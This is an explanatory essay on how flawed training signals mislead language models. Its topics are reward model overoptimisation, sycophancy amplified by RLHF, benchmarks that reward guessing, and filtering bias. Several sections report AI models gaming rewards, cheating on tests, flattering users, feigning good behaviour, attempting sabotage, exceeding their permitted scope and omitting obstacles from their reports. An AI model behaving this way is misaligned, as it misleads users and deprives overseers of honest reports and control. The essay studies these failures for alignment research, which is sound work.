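According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. To study this in a language model, researchers need to know the true quality of many answers, and human ratings are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores, called gold scores, as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict the labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against one of these proxies and tracked both the proxy score and the gold score.

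They did this with reinforcement learning and also with best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Either way, the gold score rose at first and then fell while the proxy score went on rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold scores fit these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

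Here $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the proxy's errors outweigh that gain. For best-of-$n$ with the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gold score peaks at 1 when $d = 2$, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 147 answers. It falls to 0.75 at $d = 3$, or about 22,000 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

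Noise explains part of the shortfall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Then the gold score rises on average by only half as much as the proxy score, because choosing answers with high proxy scores also favors those whose noise happens to be positive. But this kind of noise would only slow the rise in the gold score, not make it fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers that differ from those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may keep giving extra credit for length even when it no longer helps the reader.

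Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold score peaked higher. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Language model size mattered less, although the team tried only two sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger model started with a higher gold score and gained less, but its peak came at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Adding a KL penalty affected the gold score much as stopping early did, though this result may depend on the settings.

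Later work found the same pattern without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) took the curve used for reinforcement learning and fitted it to results from methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's judgments in place of gold scores. Correcting for length did not remove the decline.

Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL divergence that training may use, the largest achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

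$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

Further optimisation stops helping once $K$ reaches about $\log M$. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$, which raises the limit by only about 41%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. It fitted well even when noise reversed a third of the labels, though a plain $\log M$ fitted about equally well for the smallest reward model. Their theory assumes that the rewards of different answers are independent, so comparing two answers gives no information about a third. This is too pessimistic for real reward models, which generalise. They also selected and reweighted sampled answers instead of training a language model on the rewards.

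### How a taste for agreement becomes sycophancy

In these experiments the labels are correct by definition, but human raters may choose answers they would not want on reflection. The best-studied result of this is sycophancy.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the original model agrees with it 30% of the time and corrects it otherwise. If 60% of raters prefer agreement to correction, a reward model that fits their choices scores agreement higher by $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.405. With a KL coefficient of 0.2, the optimal model's odds of agreeing are $e^{0.405/0.2} \approx 7.6$ times as high as the original model's, so it agrees about 76% of the time.

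| Raters who prefer agreement | Answers that agree after training |
|---|---|
| 40% | 5% |
| 50% | 30% |
| 55% | 54% |
| 60% | 76% |

Training turns a mild preference for false agreement among raters into a strong tendency in the model, and it nearly eliminates false agreement if raters slightly disfavor it.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that when training pressure is weak, agreement with false beliefs increases if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Whether it increases depends on the average log-odds of the raters' choices, so a few strong preferences can outweigh many weak ones. If raters favour agreement by 60 to 40 in nine pairs out of ten but favour correction by 99 to 1 in the tenth, the average slightly favours correction. The effect of strong training pressure is less predictable, because a few agreeing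 answers with very high rewards can dominate.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They added a user's mistaken view to factual questions, then generated 64 answers to each that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. Sampling more answers and keeping the highest-scoring one increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the rest. The prompts were designed to put pressure on the model, so the percentage does not apply to ordinary questions.

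Ratings can favour flattery. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. The problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively flattering, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts.

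More recent work suggests that raters favor agreement less strongly and less uniformly than this history implies. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded how agreeable the answers were in three sets of human comparisons: votes by users of a public website (Chatbot Arena), choices by Anthropic's crowdworkers (HH-RLHF), and choices by people in five countries (Community Alignment). The last column of the table leaves out pairs of equally agreeable answers.

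| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | More agreeable answer won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

The 59% figure is modest, but it is close to the 60% that raised agreement from 30% to 76% in the example. The comparison is loose, because many of the users' claims were true and agreeing with them was right. The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, with exceptions that depended on who did the rating. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, but less agreeable by 2.3 points in Community Alignment.

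*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can cure sycophancy. On this view, asking which answer is better makes raters reduce a complicated judgement to a single choice, and agreement still influences that choice because it is easy to notice. More data of the same kind would reproduce the same bias. But the direction of the preference changed between datasets that all used comparisons, so the form of the question can't be the whole cause.

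Sycophancy can also arise without human ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with AI judges whose instructions emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness. It agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than models whose judges played those values down. The team had picked values likely to have this effect; values chosen at random increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. Placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models, without any training.

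One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. In the example, a penalty of 0.41 cancels the raters' preference and returns the model to 30%. Shapira and colleagues prove that a correction of this form prevents any increase in sycophancy while changing the trained model as little as possible. They did not test it, and it requires a reliable detector of agreement, which is itself a proxy that training could exploit. Companies may also have a commercial reason to hesitate, since *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a study in which users rated sycophantic answers more highly and were more willing to use the model again.

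### Tests that reward guessing

A check can grade every answer correctly and still encourage bad behaviour. Kalai and colleagues argue that this happens with tests that give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a mistake or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right then has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

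They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each mistake. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when $p > t$. Abstaining always scores zero.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 ($t = 0.5$) | Penalty of 9 ($t = 0.9$) |
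|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −3.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

In the example of 1,000 birthdays, a model that knows 800 and admits it doesn't know the rest scores 800 points under any of these rules. Without a penalty for wrong answers, a model that knows the same 800 and guesses the other 200 has an expected score of about 800.5, so it ranks higher despite making more than 199 false statements on average. With a penalty of 9 points per wrong answer, its expected score falls to about −995.

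The calculation shows that an incentive exists, but not how much of the hallucination in current models it causes. The incentive affects training directly if developers use such a test as the reward, and indirectly if they choose training methods by benchmark scores. Kalai and colleagues argue that adding another hallucination benchmark would not remove the incentive, because a cautious model would still score worse on all the others. They want the main benchmarks to change their scoring. Ideally, the penalty for a mistake would reflect the harm it does. That harm differs between a quiz and a medical question, so they settle for thresholds that are somewhat arbitrary but stated openly.

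### When cheating pays

Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in a reward, for instance by writing a program that fools its tests without doing the job. The obvious risk is that the model will cheat on similar tasks. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported wider effects in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*.

In one experiment, researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with rewards on some of Anthropic's real training tasks, where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat. It also began to feign good behaviour, cooperate with malicious users and attempt sabotage when working as a coding agent, though it was rewarded only for passing tests. Safety training on ordinary chat prompts restored good behaviour in chat-like evaluations but not in agent tasks. Preventing the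 cheating, using more varied safety training, and inoculation (telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable) were effective remedies.

A simplified example shows how rewarding one act could encourage others, and why inoculation might help. Suppose a model behaves like a conscientious programmer 99% of the time and like an unscrupulous one 1% of the time. The conscientious character cheats in 1% of attempts and the unscrupulous one in 50%. If training keeps only the attempts that cheated, the unscrupulous character accounts for 34% of them, so imitating them also strengthens that character's other behavior. Now suppose the prompt says that cheating is fine for this exercise, and both characters cheat half the time. The unscrupulous character then accounts for 1% of the attempts that cheated, the same share as before training. These numbers are invented, and real models need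 not divide neatly into characters.

Anthropic notes that it can be hard to choose an effective inoculation instruction in advance, and that in some cases longer training weakened the effect.

### Corrections that do not carry over

A signal may be accurate on the training examples and still fail to change the model's behaviour elsewhere. The newsletter *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* warns that training on cases that resemble a safety test can suppress the behaviour the test measures without reducing misconduct in separate audits. The model's score then improves, but the test becomes a less reliable measure of misconduct.

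Adding documents about well-behaved AI to the training data worked well in *Alignment Pretraining* but did not help in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, which used that study's documents in a training stage between pretraining and post-training. Documents about badly behaved AI made the model less aligned in situations close to those they described, but this effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. On more realistic tests of chat and agent work, it made no substantial difference whether the documents showed good or bad behaviour. OpenAI calls these early negative results and remains hopeful about other versions of the method.

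Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

In recent OpenAI models, one kind of conduct improved while another got worse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, describes a test of whether models exceed their permitted scope when a task is difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards used in the product, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. Two months later, in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that in two tests of candour the newer models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention an obstacle that had stopped their work, such as a missing file. Added instructions in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, make these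 omissions much less common. A reward for work that looks finished would encourage a model to leave out such problems, but that is only one possible explanation.

### Whose values the signal encodes

A signal that perfectly matches its raters' judgments may still not match anyone else's. Comparing Chatbot Arena with Community Alignment suggests that changing the raters and instructions can reverse what a model learns about contradicting people.

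Pooling everyone's ratings does not solve the problem. Suppose 60% of raters prefer blunt answers, 40% prefer gentle ones, and the original model writes each kind half the time. With the same KL coefficient of 0.2, the optimal model is blunt 88% of the time, so the 40% who prefer gentle answers get them only 12% of the time. Training on likelihood alone at least preserves the proportions in the training text, though those reflect who writes most online, not how many people hold a view.

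Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, argue that a single reward can't capture conflicting values, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, when users want different trade-offs. They train one model to follow weights written in the prompt, for example 80% harmless and 20% helpful, and concentrate training on the weights where it currently performs worst. This gives users more choice, but somebody still has to define the qualities users can weight and decide how far they may lower the weight on harmlessness, for instance when a user asks for instructions to make a bomb, which is one of the paper's examples.

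The signal can also be wrong before training begins, when filters determine whose writing a model learns from. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Jesse Dodge and colleagues examined a large web corpus whose makers had removed every page containing a banned word. This disproportionately removed text by and about minority groups. A word list can't distinguish an insult from people discussing their own sexuality, for instance. More data can make up for good text lost to random filtering errors, but when the errors fall mostly on the same groups, a larger corpus with the same filter underrepresents those groups just as much.

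### Whether these failures grow with power

The evidence on model size is mixed. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, larger reward models withstood more optimisation, and the larger language model did not exploit its reward model more than the smaller one did. In the later study of DPO and similar methods, smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. The fall from 48% to 0% in OpenAI's scope test is also evidence against a simple rule that more powerful models misbehave more. However, Shapira and colleagues cite several papers in which sycophancy increased with model size.

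Ability also matters because a model can't be rewarded for a cheat it never finds. If a reward has a flaw that a weak model would hit on once in a million attempts and a strong one once in a thousand, then in 10,000 training attempts the weak model has a 1% chance of finding it, while the strong one is almost certain to. The same flaw can therefore stay hidden until a better model is trained. Gao and colleagues warned in 2022 that their curves might break down once models could deliberately manipulate a reward model, which theirs could not.

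Greater optimisation also requires much more data. If the useful divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, as Aouad and colleagues find, raising it from 5 to 10 nats takes about 150 times as many comparisons. Developers can get some of these from AI judges, but this may add the judges' biases.

### Inspecting and revising the signal

The best reply is that developers can examine a flawed signal and change it. They can give a reward model any pair of answers and see which scores higher, as Shapira and colleagues did. A pretraining corpus is harder to examine because nobody can read all of it, and it is hard to predict from the text alone what a model will learn.

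Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, partly automate the examination. Their program, Obj-Disco, compares copies of a model saved during reward training. It finds the prompts where its current list of objectives explains the rewards worst and asks a language model to describe how the answers changed. It then adds to the list the description that most improves the fit, provided AI judges can use it to score answers consistently and the scores follow a smooth trend. On popular open reward models, the lists accounted for more than 90% of the reward's behaviour. In one case study, the program found that a reward intended for safety was also making the model more willing to discuss illegal acts.

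The unexplained part could still include a rare and serious flaw, and because the method requires a smooth trend, it might miss a cheat that appears suddenly. The method also needs saved copies of the model, so the model has already learned the bad incentive by the time anyone can read about it.

Updating the reward model can help considerably when it mispredicts raters' preferences. If developers collect new comparisons and train a new reward model $k$ times during optimization, the curve for reinforcement learning implies that the final gold score rises by $\beta d \log k$, assuming that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round. With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.25$ and $d = 10$, four rounds would raise the gold score from 4.2 to 7.7.

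But new comparisons from the same raters repeat the raters' biases. Correcting those biases requires different raters, different instructions or an explicit penalty, and someone has to notice the problem first. Users could see GPT-4o's flattery, but an assistant's failure to mention a missing file is much harder for them to notice.
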